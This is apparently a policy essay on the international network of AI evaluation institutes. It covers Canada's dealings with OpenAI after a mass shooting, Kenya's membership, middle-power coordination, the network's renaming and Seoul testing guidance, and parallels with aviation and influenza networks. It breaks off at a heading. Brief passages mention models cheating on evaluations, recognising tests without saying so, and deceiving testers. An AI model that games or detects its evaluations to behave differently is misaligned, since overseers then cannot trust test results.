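On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier for misusing it "in furtherance of violent activities", but had not told the police. The shooter had then opened a second account.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and ministers came away disappointed. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened new legislation. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Solomon that it would have reported the account under its new rules, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

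In March, Sam Altman agreed to provide a report on the systems OpenAI was developing to identify dangerous users, CKOM reported. He also agreed to set up a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Solomon only asked Canada's institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office after Altman had agreed to both.

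On April 10, Solomon announced that the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). Less than three weeks later, he corrected himself, saying the institute was still settling with OpenAI exactly what it would receive, including sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026)). The institute lists a July blog post on what evaluators should share, but no report on OpenAI.

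According to the public record, Canada's government got several promises from OpenAI, and its institute secured a negotiation. Public anger and the threat of a law led to the promises, most of which OpenAI had made before the institute had a role.

The information was also unusual because a test of ChatGPT could not have revealed how OpenAI decides whether to call the police. OpenAI's software had flagged the account, but its employees chose not to report it. An institute that normally measures what models can do is not an obvious judge of that choice, though its staff may understand the company's documents better than other officials would.

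Solomon then weakened his own position by telling reporters that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". If OpenAI believed that, it had a reason to negotiate slowly, because doing so would also delay the law. A government in this position could set a date after which it would legislate with whatever information it had.

Other countries could copy Canada's approach only after a disaster of their own, and the pressure fades as public attention moves on. The approach also did little to help the institute with unreleased models. Canada gained access to Claude Mythos in June through its cyber security centre.

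### Kenya's seat without an institute

Kenya has been a member since 2024 but has announced few details of an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office anywhere in Africa. A year later, Kenya was still not among the eleven jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues say have an evaluation body. Under a Kenyan AI bill, companies would have to assess risks and a regulator would accredit AI auditors, but the bill had not become law by July 2026.

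Membership lets Kenyan officials join discussions about methods that other countries may later adopt. They can learn how testing works before paying for a laboratory. Kenya also wrote new tasks for the 2025 tests on fraud and leaks. But without its own testers, Kenya cannot check other members' reports or tell its government whether a new model is dangerous.

Kenya is the network's only African member, and its membership supports the network's stated aim of including countries at all levels of development. Kenya can also help with questions that other members would probably miss. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election. The network's joint tests, by contrast, have concentrated on hacking, fraud, leaks and chatbot safeguards.

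When ten members endorse a method, outsiders may assume that ten teams have tried it, unless the network states who ran the tests. Its reports on the joint exercises mostly include this information.

Segun and colleagues propose a shared African institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. A shared institute would need fewer specialists than separate national ones, but it would also need a host, steady funding and governments willing to use its findings. The main objection is that few governments have much to contribute yet. Only 26.8% of the African states in Segun and colleagues' data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

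### Sharing testers and computers

Other middle powers have a similar shortage of expertise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. A joint testing team would address that weakness. Canada, Singapore, Australia and South Korea together have perhaps $30 million a year for their institutes, which is well short of the UK institute's budget but enough to employ a respectable team.

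In 2024 the UK's AI safety institute agreed to share its priority access to public research computers with its Canadian counterpart for joint research, and both governments promised to arrange staff exchanges, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. Canada's institute later pledged $1 million to research led by the UK institute, according to BetaKit's headline, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

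When Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on October 13, 2026, they were still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). They also plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This suits secret material, but it excludes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Kenya, and ties Canada more closely to the two countries that a middle-power group would want to depend on less.

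Governments would have to lend a joint team scarce specialists for years and accept findings by foreigners. The strongest objection is that adding testers would not give the team more access to unreleased models. The team could still test every important model as soon as it was released and publish the results within weeks, which no smaller institute now does regularly.

A shortage of computing power is a less serious obstacle to testing than to training, because testing needs far less of it. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves about 5% for everyone else. But even the Australian institute could afford a hundred test runs, which would come to about $17,000 at the median cost of the UK institute's Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

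Sharing computers matters much more to governments that want to build their own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share large training runs, data and testing, and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and governments would have to commit to buying from one another so that the new suppliers had customers.

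The plan's weak point is its dependence on US chips. Japan's Noetra project intends to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which remain subject to US export rules. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to a rival group by attaching conditions to such chips. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning countries in Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, against joining "duplicative initiatives". The draft was apparently aimed at China's new AI organization, but its wording could also cover a group of US allies.

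*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) raises a different objection. In June, the US government shut down Fable 5, cutting off its allies as a side effect. Leicht then argued that if frontier models prove decisive and the US stays unreliable, a country will need its own frontier model, and anything less would be "sovereignty theatre". Competing at the frontier is so expensive that this is a poor plan for most governments. It would also do little for safety testing, because testers could not learn what an unreleased American model can do by testing a Japanese or European one.

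### Sharing a market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This is the only one of these proposals that could force a developer to hand over a model.

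Canada's share of AI use shows why smaller countries would need to act as a group to get developers to accept testing. Canada ranks eighth in the world for use of Anthropic's Claude but accounts for only 2.6% of the total, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. A company could give up a market of that size more easily than it could give up India, Japan, Brazil and the EU at once. The group would need matching laws, an agreed test and enough testers to finish it quickly. If the developer of a popular model refused the test, members would also have to do without the model while their competitors elsewhere used it.

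That last condition is the hardest to meet. Each government would be tempted to make an exception for itself, and the developer could offer early access to whichever member gave way first. Washington could also retaliate with export controls or tariffs. At a June event in Ottawa, an adviser argued that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips to be heard (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, concludes instead that safety advocates should help these countries pursue their national interests rather than global governance.

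Leicht is probably right that few governments will give up a useful product for the sake of a common safety rule. But countries also have a national interest in knowing whether a model could attack their hospitals, and a smaller group of countries might act on it. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favors partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best. Singapore's test methods, Japan's purchasing rules and the EU's legal powers would complement one another well.

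Governments have so far agreed on less than this. In September 2026, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Norway and Finland led the statement, and Australia, Canada and Singapore signed it, but the UK did not. The statement does not commit the signatories to keeping untested models off the market, and only one of them, the EU, already has a law that would let it do so.

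## The network's change of name, coordinator and purpose

The smaller institutes have little early access to models to offer one another, so the network is the main place where they work with British and American testers. In the network's first two years, the United States gave up the chair, Britain became coordinator, and the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The members' joint work also shifted from running tests to writing advice on how to run them.

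### A chair but no treasury

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was the first chair. At the launch in November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that members had yet to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. The members have published no charter or voting rules since. They seem to work by consensus. All ten agreed on the mission statement, and when talks in late 2025 failed to settle how flexible a template for test reports should be, the members listed it as an open question.

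Nobody has announced a budget or a secretariat either. The more than $11 million announced at the launch was the sum of separate pledges for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, and none of it was for running the network. The largest contribution for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia's science agency and three private funders pledged the rest.

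Membership therefore requires little more from a government than staff time and travel, so a member can easily stay or gradually stop taking part. Someone also has to call the meetings and draft the papers, and there are no permanent staff to take over if the chair loses interest.

### Paris without the testers

That became a practical problem within three months. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and the next AI summit opened in Paris on February 10. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had canceled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, including the institute's representatives. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two advisers from the White House science office. The network presented its second joint exercise in Paris, apparently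 without technical staff from the United States, which chaired the network.

Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Vance used the summit to criticize "hand-wringing about safety", and that the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The UK institute took its new name days later. It also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation.

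The American absence was brief, and the United States attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

### San Diego and a new name

In early December 2025, the US center hosted the network's members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. At the meeting, the network took a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, does not explain why the network changed its chair or what a coordinator may decide. The UK institute has since referred to its role as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a term of one year.

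Two months later came the American account. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US center with founding the network. It also gives the clearest public reason for the center to stay, which is to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the center will keep advocating for US interests there. Other members presumably have national interests in mind too, but this will not reassure a government that already doubts American test results.

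Also on February 13, the members published what they had agreed. UK AISI lists eight points. Several are basic, such as deciding what a test is for before running it. Others would change how some institutes report their work. Evaluators should describe each test separately, state how uncertain the result is, and write their main findings so that policymakers without technical training can understand them.

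### The report that Washington did not endorse

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit had also commissioned a regular scientific review of AI's capabilities and risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), the second full edition, came out in early February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword.

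The United States endorsed the first edition of the report in 2025. This time it commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final text, while China and the EU both backed it. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed the US decision and said, "The greater the consensus around the world, the better." The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the findings or were avoiding international agreements in general.

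The refusal was largely symbolic, since the experts did not need American approval to publish. It did not directly affect the network, because the report is a separate project. But within two weeks the US government had declined to endorse an international summary of the risks and had promoted an international list of testing practices. It evidently objected more to a shared public judgment about the risks than to technical cooperation.

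Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was blunter on February 20: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He was speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where the network's members planned to meet again. He welcomed the removal of "safety" from the summit's name and complained that too many international forums kept up an atmosphere of fear. The network can survive under such a policy because it doesn't govern anyone; neither its members nor AI developers have to follow its advice.

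### What the Seoul guidance asks of a tester

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first full guidance document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for companies and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and assumes evaluators will use existing tests.

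An evaluator should first write down why the test is necessary and exactly what it should measure. "Ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is an acceptable target because it limits what anyone can claim from the score. The evaluator then looks for a set of questions, reads some of them, and checks that they are neither so easy that every good model passes nor so well known that models may have trained on them.

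The advice on comparing models addresses the mismatched scores in the network's 2024 pilot. The members now recommend that teams always use the same scoring, but instructions may differ if the aim is to find the best a model can do. Under this rule, the pilot's six-point gap from different scoring was an error. The nine-point gap from different instructions could be legitimate, as long as each team stated whether it was measuring a model's best or typical performance.

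Finding a model's best performance takes trial and error, which can inflate the score if the evaluator practices on the questions that will be scored. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they have finished adjusting.

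This protection makes the final score less precise. The American hacking test has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. For a model that solves 45% of them, the standard error is about 16 percentage points on ten tasks, twice what it is on all 40. The members note that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a team with a very large set of tasks need not use most of it for adjustments. The loss of precision remains a problem for small sets of difficult, expensive tasks.

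During the test, evaluators should keep complete logs, record the model's version and who hosted it, and state whether its safeguards were on. If another AI model marks the answers, people should check a representative sample. This is sensible because the network had trouble with its AI judge in Japanese and Telugu. Evaluators should also look for cheating and report any sign that a model identified the task as a possible test. The members concede that a model may do this without stating it in its output, and that there is no settled way to measure it yet.

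### An American draft and a British coordinator

Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline on automated tests that the US center had released for public comment. It guided the Seoul document's three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be under control. The members also refer readers to the draft for more detail on setting objectives, choosing tests, adjusting settings and writing code. Their main addition is advice for outside evaluators, especially on bringing out a model's abilities.

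Other members' work appears too. The three-way split comes from the UK institute, which also wrote a paper with the US center on how to read test logs. Singapore supplied a starter kit and testing software. Australia's institute contributed only eight months after the government announced it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

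UK AISI summarizes the shorter papers that three members published alongside the guidance. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole product instead of the model inside it, and recommends realistic test environments and both human and automated marking. France's paper is for evaluators who are short of time, money or expertise. It recommends that they first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

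*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer and give almost every score with a range showing how much it could vary by chance. It names network members among the trusted bodies that could receive details of a jailbreak too dangerous to publish. That would be a new and useful function, but the network has no public rules for handling such material. Canada also lists a paper from the EU AI Office's safety unit in the same series.

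The guidance omits most of the hardest questions, including attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications, although agents caused the break-ins that alarmed governments that summer. For now, the guidance is most useful for a kind of test that is becoming inadequate for the most advanced models. The members plan to work on agents next.

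### The mission of 2024, item by item

In its original mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" and set four priorities. Members have made clear progress on only one of them since the renaming.

| Priority in 2024 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Work on how to measure capabilities. Public statements no longer mention the joint research agenda on synthetic content. |
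| Common best practices for testing | Eight points of agreement in February 2026, then the Seoul guidance |
| Shared approaches to interpreting test results | Outside the scope of the Seoul guidance, though Canada's paper gives some advice |
| Inclusion of countries at all levels of development | Advice to test in different languages and cultures. The membership is still the original ten. |

The third item is the most serious loss, because two governments can run the same test in the same way, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. In 2024 the members wanted a common framework for such judgments, and agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many groups, regularly updated and reproducible. The later documents develop the parts about transparency and reproducibility but contain much less about what a government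 should do with a result.

### Is the network "increasingly nominal"?

In April 2026, Rost argued that US withdrawal from joint testing had made the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". Rost cites Khlaaf's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, which does not mention the network, the United States or joint tests. In that February 2025 statement, Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that Britain's new partnership with its defense laboratory could lead to superficial checks on military AI. Rost also refers to American "joint testing commitments", but the network's mission statement contained none.

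The claim could still be true despite its weak citation. That depends on what counts as withdrawal, because a government can remain a member while doing very little.

The United States has kept its formal membership, and every list of members, including the one in the Seoul guidance, has the same ten names. The country has also kept up much of its attendance, missing Paris at the technical level but going to Vancouver and hosting the San Diego meeting. Before the Delhi summit, NIST promised that the center would keep taking part in the network's discussions. The British account of the Seoul meeting does not list the governments that attended.

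The US center stopped testing with the network but continued to help write its methods. It did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and the network as a whole has published no exercise since. But the center's draft is the main outside source for the Seoul guidance, and its staff have continued to write papers and test models with the UK institute.

The United States has mostly withheld political backing. NIST defended the network in February 2026, but as a way to advance American interests, and Kratsios rejected global governance a week later. His views matter more now that his office is one of two in the White House due to supervise senior officials from the center. If he decided that the network had become a form of governance, the center could hardly keep attending on its own initiative.

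Rost's description therefore fits the joint tests but not the work on methods. Rost also blames the US government too much, since the other members had already run one exercise without American help.

The guidance came out three months after Rost's paper and is the best evidence against the claim, but it shows only that members can agree on a text. They have not yet published a test of whether the guidance works. Three institutes could repeat the 2024 pilot using the guidance and check whether their initial scores are closer together than they were in the pilot. The test would cost little, and an open-weight model would be sufficient.

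### Retreat or narrower purpose?

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the dropped word in its headline, and critics had already described a wider shift away from safety. Kraus noted that the G7 countries' 2025 statement on AI did not use the word "safety", and attributed much of the change to the Trump administration. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argued that Britain, the network's new coordinator, had aligned itself with the new priorities of the United States, the former chair.

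*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioral tests, argues that the institutes' renamings and the summits' changing titles each had their own cause, but together moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. The pattern continued in May 2026, when NIST's industry consortium dropped "safety" from its name (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

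Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. The UK institute still studies whether models deceive their testers and whether people could lose control of them, although Opinio Juris claims that the British and American bodies now focus only on security risks. Kraus also gives reasons unrelated to Trump. France, a member of the network, began resisting strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when it had a promising French AI company to protect.

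The milder reading is that the members chose a purpose they could all support. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable tests. The old name also no longer described the membership. By December 2025, only Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had a body called an AI safety institute, and Australia had just announced its own.

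There is no public evidence that the United States threatened to leave or demanded the new name. But the word "safety" had become a liability in Washington. Kraus notes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the US center had dropped the word from its name six months earlier. An official could more easily justify a trip to San Diego for a network about measurement, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told the center to develop guidelines and voluntary standards.

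The milder reading fits the network's tests better. Its first exercise, under the old name, used school mathematics, and none of its exercises checked an unreleased model for catastrophic risks. The UK institute still does such checks itself. But the critics are right about the network's other ambitions. Members have stopped talking publicly about a common approach to judging risks, and a network committed only to measurement seems unlikely to take that up again.

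### After Seoul

The network has not publicly reported a meeting since July 2026. That autumn its coordinator, the UK institute, faced a more urgent problem when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request but gave the institute no explanation at the time.

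The administration reversed its position in October after Narayan lobbied for the change. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain had replaced the United States as head of the network but still needed American consent for the work that gave it most of its expertise.

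Britain also wants to lead on the political questions that the network avoids. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the UK could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main subject of the UK's G20 presidency. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The network would struggle to do this work because it has no permanent staff and its members are not obliged to share information with one another.

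Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, instead proposes linking the network to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions and presented its first report in July 2026. Finlay (2026) argues in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that this would bring a more global view to decisions about what to measure and how. The panel would gain contact with people who run tests, and the institutes would hear from countries outside the network.

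The United States is the obvious obstacle. Kratsios had singled out the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum that receives the panel's work, as an example of fearful international discussion. When the dialogue met in Geneva in July, the United States sent a White House adviser to speak but took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. With a formal link, the network could lose the American participation that its technical focus has helped preserve.

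An informal link to the UN panel would be easier. Bengio already co-chairs the panel and leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel could use the Seoul guidance, which is public, to judge which test results are credible, and individual institutes could brief the panel without committing the network's other nine members.

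## Aviation safety and influenza monitoring when the leading country lost trust or left

The AI network is only two years old, too new to show what would happen if its leading members declined. Older networks in aviation safety and influenza monitoring provide a longer record. Aviation authorities around the world relied on American safety approvals until two crashes in 2018 and 2019 damaged their trust. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), which runs the laboratory network that recommends strains for each season's influenza vaccine.

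### Keohane and Verdier on life after a leader

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that international cooperation can outlast the dominance of the country that led it. Many political scientists in the early 1980s expected cooperation to decay along with American dominance. Keohane accepted that a dominant power often helps to create shared rules, as the United States did for the world economy after the Second World War, but argued that rules are easier to keep than to create. Once rules exist, members know more about one another's conduct, can reach new agreements more easily, and risk their reputations if they break promises. Countries that still gain from this have good reason to keep cooperating when the leader weakens, provided they share enough interests.

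In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls arguing that the United States could no longer make and enforce the rules, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership.

*Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), by the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, examines informal networks of national regulators, which resemble the AI network more closely than trade treaties do. Regulators answer to their own governments, and a network can neither punish a member nor compensate one that loses by an agreement. Such networks therefore work well when every member gains from a common practice, but badly when interests conflict. Verdier is more cautious about them than Anne-Marie Slaughter and others, who had welcomed them as a way to govern the world without a world government. A reply, Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory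 Networks and Their Limits* (2009), defends the networks by pointing to achievements such as common rules on bank capital.

If Keohane is right, members should keep sharing information and following the old procedures after a leader declines, though perhaps with less money. On Verdier's account, they will do so only while the burden on each member is small, and in a serious conflict each regulator will rely on whatever power it has at home.

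### How American approval came to count abroad

A new airliner needs a type certificate, an official finding that its design is safe, from the aviation authority of the country responsible for the design. Authorities in other countries decide how much of the safety review to repeat before they approve the aircraft themselves. American companies built most of the Western world's airliners in the decades after the Second World War, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more practice at certifying them than any other authority. Other authorities seldom saw a reason to repeat the FAA's work, which would have taken them years.

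Europe later acquired comparable skill by certifying Airbus aircraft, a job the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now does. A 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU lets the FAA and EASA streamline their checks of each other's approvals, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The FAA let some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, so a foreign authority that accepted the FAA's certification of a Boeing aircraft was also trusting those employees.

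### Three days in March 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and one in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

China grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, although its airlines flew nearly 100 of them, more than any other country's. On the same day the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the MAX airworthy. EASA grounded it on March 12, and the FAA followed on March 13, citing evidence from the crash site and improved satellite data that suggested a link between the accidents. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis.

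The FAA argued that a regulator should act on data, and it did ground the aircraft once it had them. China's motives may have been mixed, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time. But Australia, Singapore and the Europeans also grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, which they could do without its permission. They had no proof of the cause but decided that two crashes of a new model within five months were reason enough.

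### An American regulator under foreign review

The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine its work. The participants were the FAA, NASA, and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). They submitted their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), on October 11.

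Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it gave the FAA, according to Reuters. The reviewers also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and those specialists knew too little about MCAS. They saw signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who had FAA authority to approve design changes, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the report a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the world's leading aviation authority.

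The review hurt the FAA's reputation for competence, but it was also unusually open, because the agency let a Chinese authority, among others, inspect how it had approved an American product. The review gave foreign authorities specific faults to look for in later certificates, so they did not have to either trust the FAA completely or redo its work from scratch.

However, EASA's expertise had not prevented the accidents. The agency had validated the MAX before the aircraft entered service in Europe and had missed the flaw. A capable second authority adds little if it accepts the first authority's judgment on the critical issue without checking it.

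### What Europe now checks for itself

According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *B737 MAX return to service report*, EASA carried out its own extended design review before letting the MAX fly again. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. China published its conditions in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

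EASA also wanted changes that the FAA had not demanded for the aircraft's return, and asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing studied the idea, declined, and offered to develop a different improvement within two years that would detect most sensor failures and help pilots find reliable data. According to Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return*, EASA published a long, specific list of further work, while the FAA acknowledged that more was needed but published no such list.

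The next dispute concerned the Boeing 777X, a larger airliner. In January 2021 Boeing announced a delay, and Broderick, Flottau and Norris reported in *Latest Boeing 777X Delay Driven By EASA's Concerns* that regulatory scrutiny would add at least a year to its certification, mostly because of EASA's concerns. Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, later said that the two agencies had read some rules differently and had found a solution in each case (Aviation Week, *EASA Chief Confirms Progress In Boeing 777X Certification Talks*).

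When EASA validates American aircraft, it still gives special attention to a list of technical subjects rather than checking everything, and it revises the list as it learns from projects and accidents. In December 2025 EASA (2025) added the use of multicore processors and the risk of running off the runway, and removed two older items on commercial electronics. The 2008 agreement is also still in place. In Aviation Week's *Ky*, EASA's head called it "a very good framework" even after the MAX crashes.

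Shepardson's *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* reports that by June 2026 officials from both agencies were describing much better relations and working on an agreement to share data. The FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version, that October. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that it has an improved angle-of-attack system and that airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash, to fit similar protections to every MAX already in service.

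Keohane's argument fits this history well, because the agreement survived the leader's loss of reputation and still saves both sides work. Verdier's also fits, though less obviously. Boeing and Airbus are rivals, and their regulators' interests can conflict. When EASA imposed costs on Boeing, it relied on its legal control of the European market, not on any power of the international network. The FAA itself now requires better angle-of-attack protection across the fleet, which suggests that EASA's concern was sound and that it was not just helping Airbus.

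### How 50 people choose a flu vaccine

WHO's influenza network dates from 1952. Flu viruses change so quickly that manufacturers need new instructions on which viruses to target twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Making and distributing a vaccine takes six to eight months, so experts have to choose the viruses long before they know which ones will spread.

Influenza monitoring starts in national laboratories in more than 130 countries. The network's laboratories test between 50,000 and 150,000 samples a week, according to training slides from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The national laboratories identify the type of flu and send selected viruses to seven larger laboratories, called collaborating centers, in Atlanta, Memphis, London, Melbourne, Tokyo, Beijing and Koltsovo, Russia.

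The centers read the viruses' genes and test whether existing vaccines are likely to work. They infect ferrets with a known virus, take blood serum containing the animals' antibodies, and dilute it step by step to see how well it still blocks newer viruses. The result is called a titer, and a titer of 320 means the serum still works at a dilution of 1 to 320.

WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) shows how such results can decide which viruses go into a vaccine. By early 2026, a variant called subclade K dominated in many countries. Serum raised against a virus in the previous season's northern hemisphere vaccine had a titer of 320 against that virus, but 40 or less against all six recent subclade K viruses in one set of tests, at least an eightfold drop. Serum raised against a subclade K virus from Darwin, Australia, had titers of 320 to 1,280 against the same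 six. The experts recommended Darwin viruses for the next vaccine after also testing serum from vaccinated people.

About 50 scientists attended the February 2026 meeting in Istanbul. Nine formal advisers represented the collaborating centers and the regulatory laboratories that support them. Four of these advisers, including those from Atlanta and London, declared industry support for their research units. WHO published the declarations, judged that they created no conflict with the meeting's aims, and let all four take part. Canada's institute has recommended similar disclosure for AI evaluators.

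National and regional authorities make the final decision on which vaccines to approve, but they rarely have reason to ignore WHO's advice, because nobody else has comparable data from so many countries.

### What Atlanta contributed

The CDC's laboratory in Atlanta is one of the seven centers. It analyzes viruses from many countries, helps develop viruses that manufacturers can use, and supplies reference material to other laboratories. Its scientists had always strongly influenced which strains went into the vaccine, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The United States was also WHO's largest funder, and WHO pays to ship many of the samples between countries.

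In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO). The withdrawal took effect a year later, but the disruption began immediately. According to CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center that publishes health news, in early 2025 WHO had heard nothing from the CDC since January 24, and the CDC had stopped reporting flu data through the usual international channels.

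A former CDC official told NPR (2025) that the Atlanta center received 427 samples from abroad or elsewhere in the network between February and July 2025, 60% fewer than a year before. Only 12 countries sent any, a drop of 65%. Some national laboratories may have worried that the center would no longer share its results with them. But Lambert (2025) reported that the other large centers also received fewer samples, partly because WHO had cut its shipping budget. Distrust of the United States therefore explains only part of the decline in Atlanta.

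### Who filled the gap

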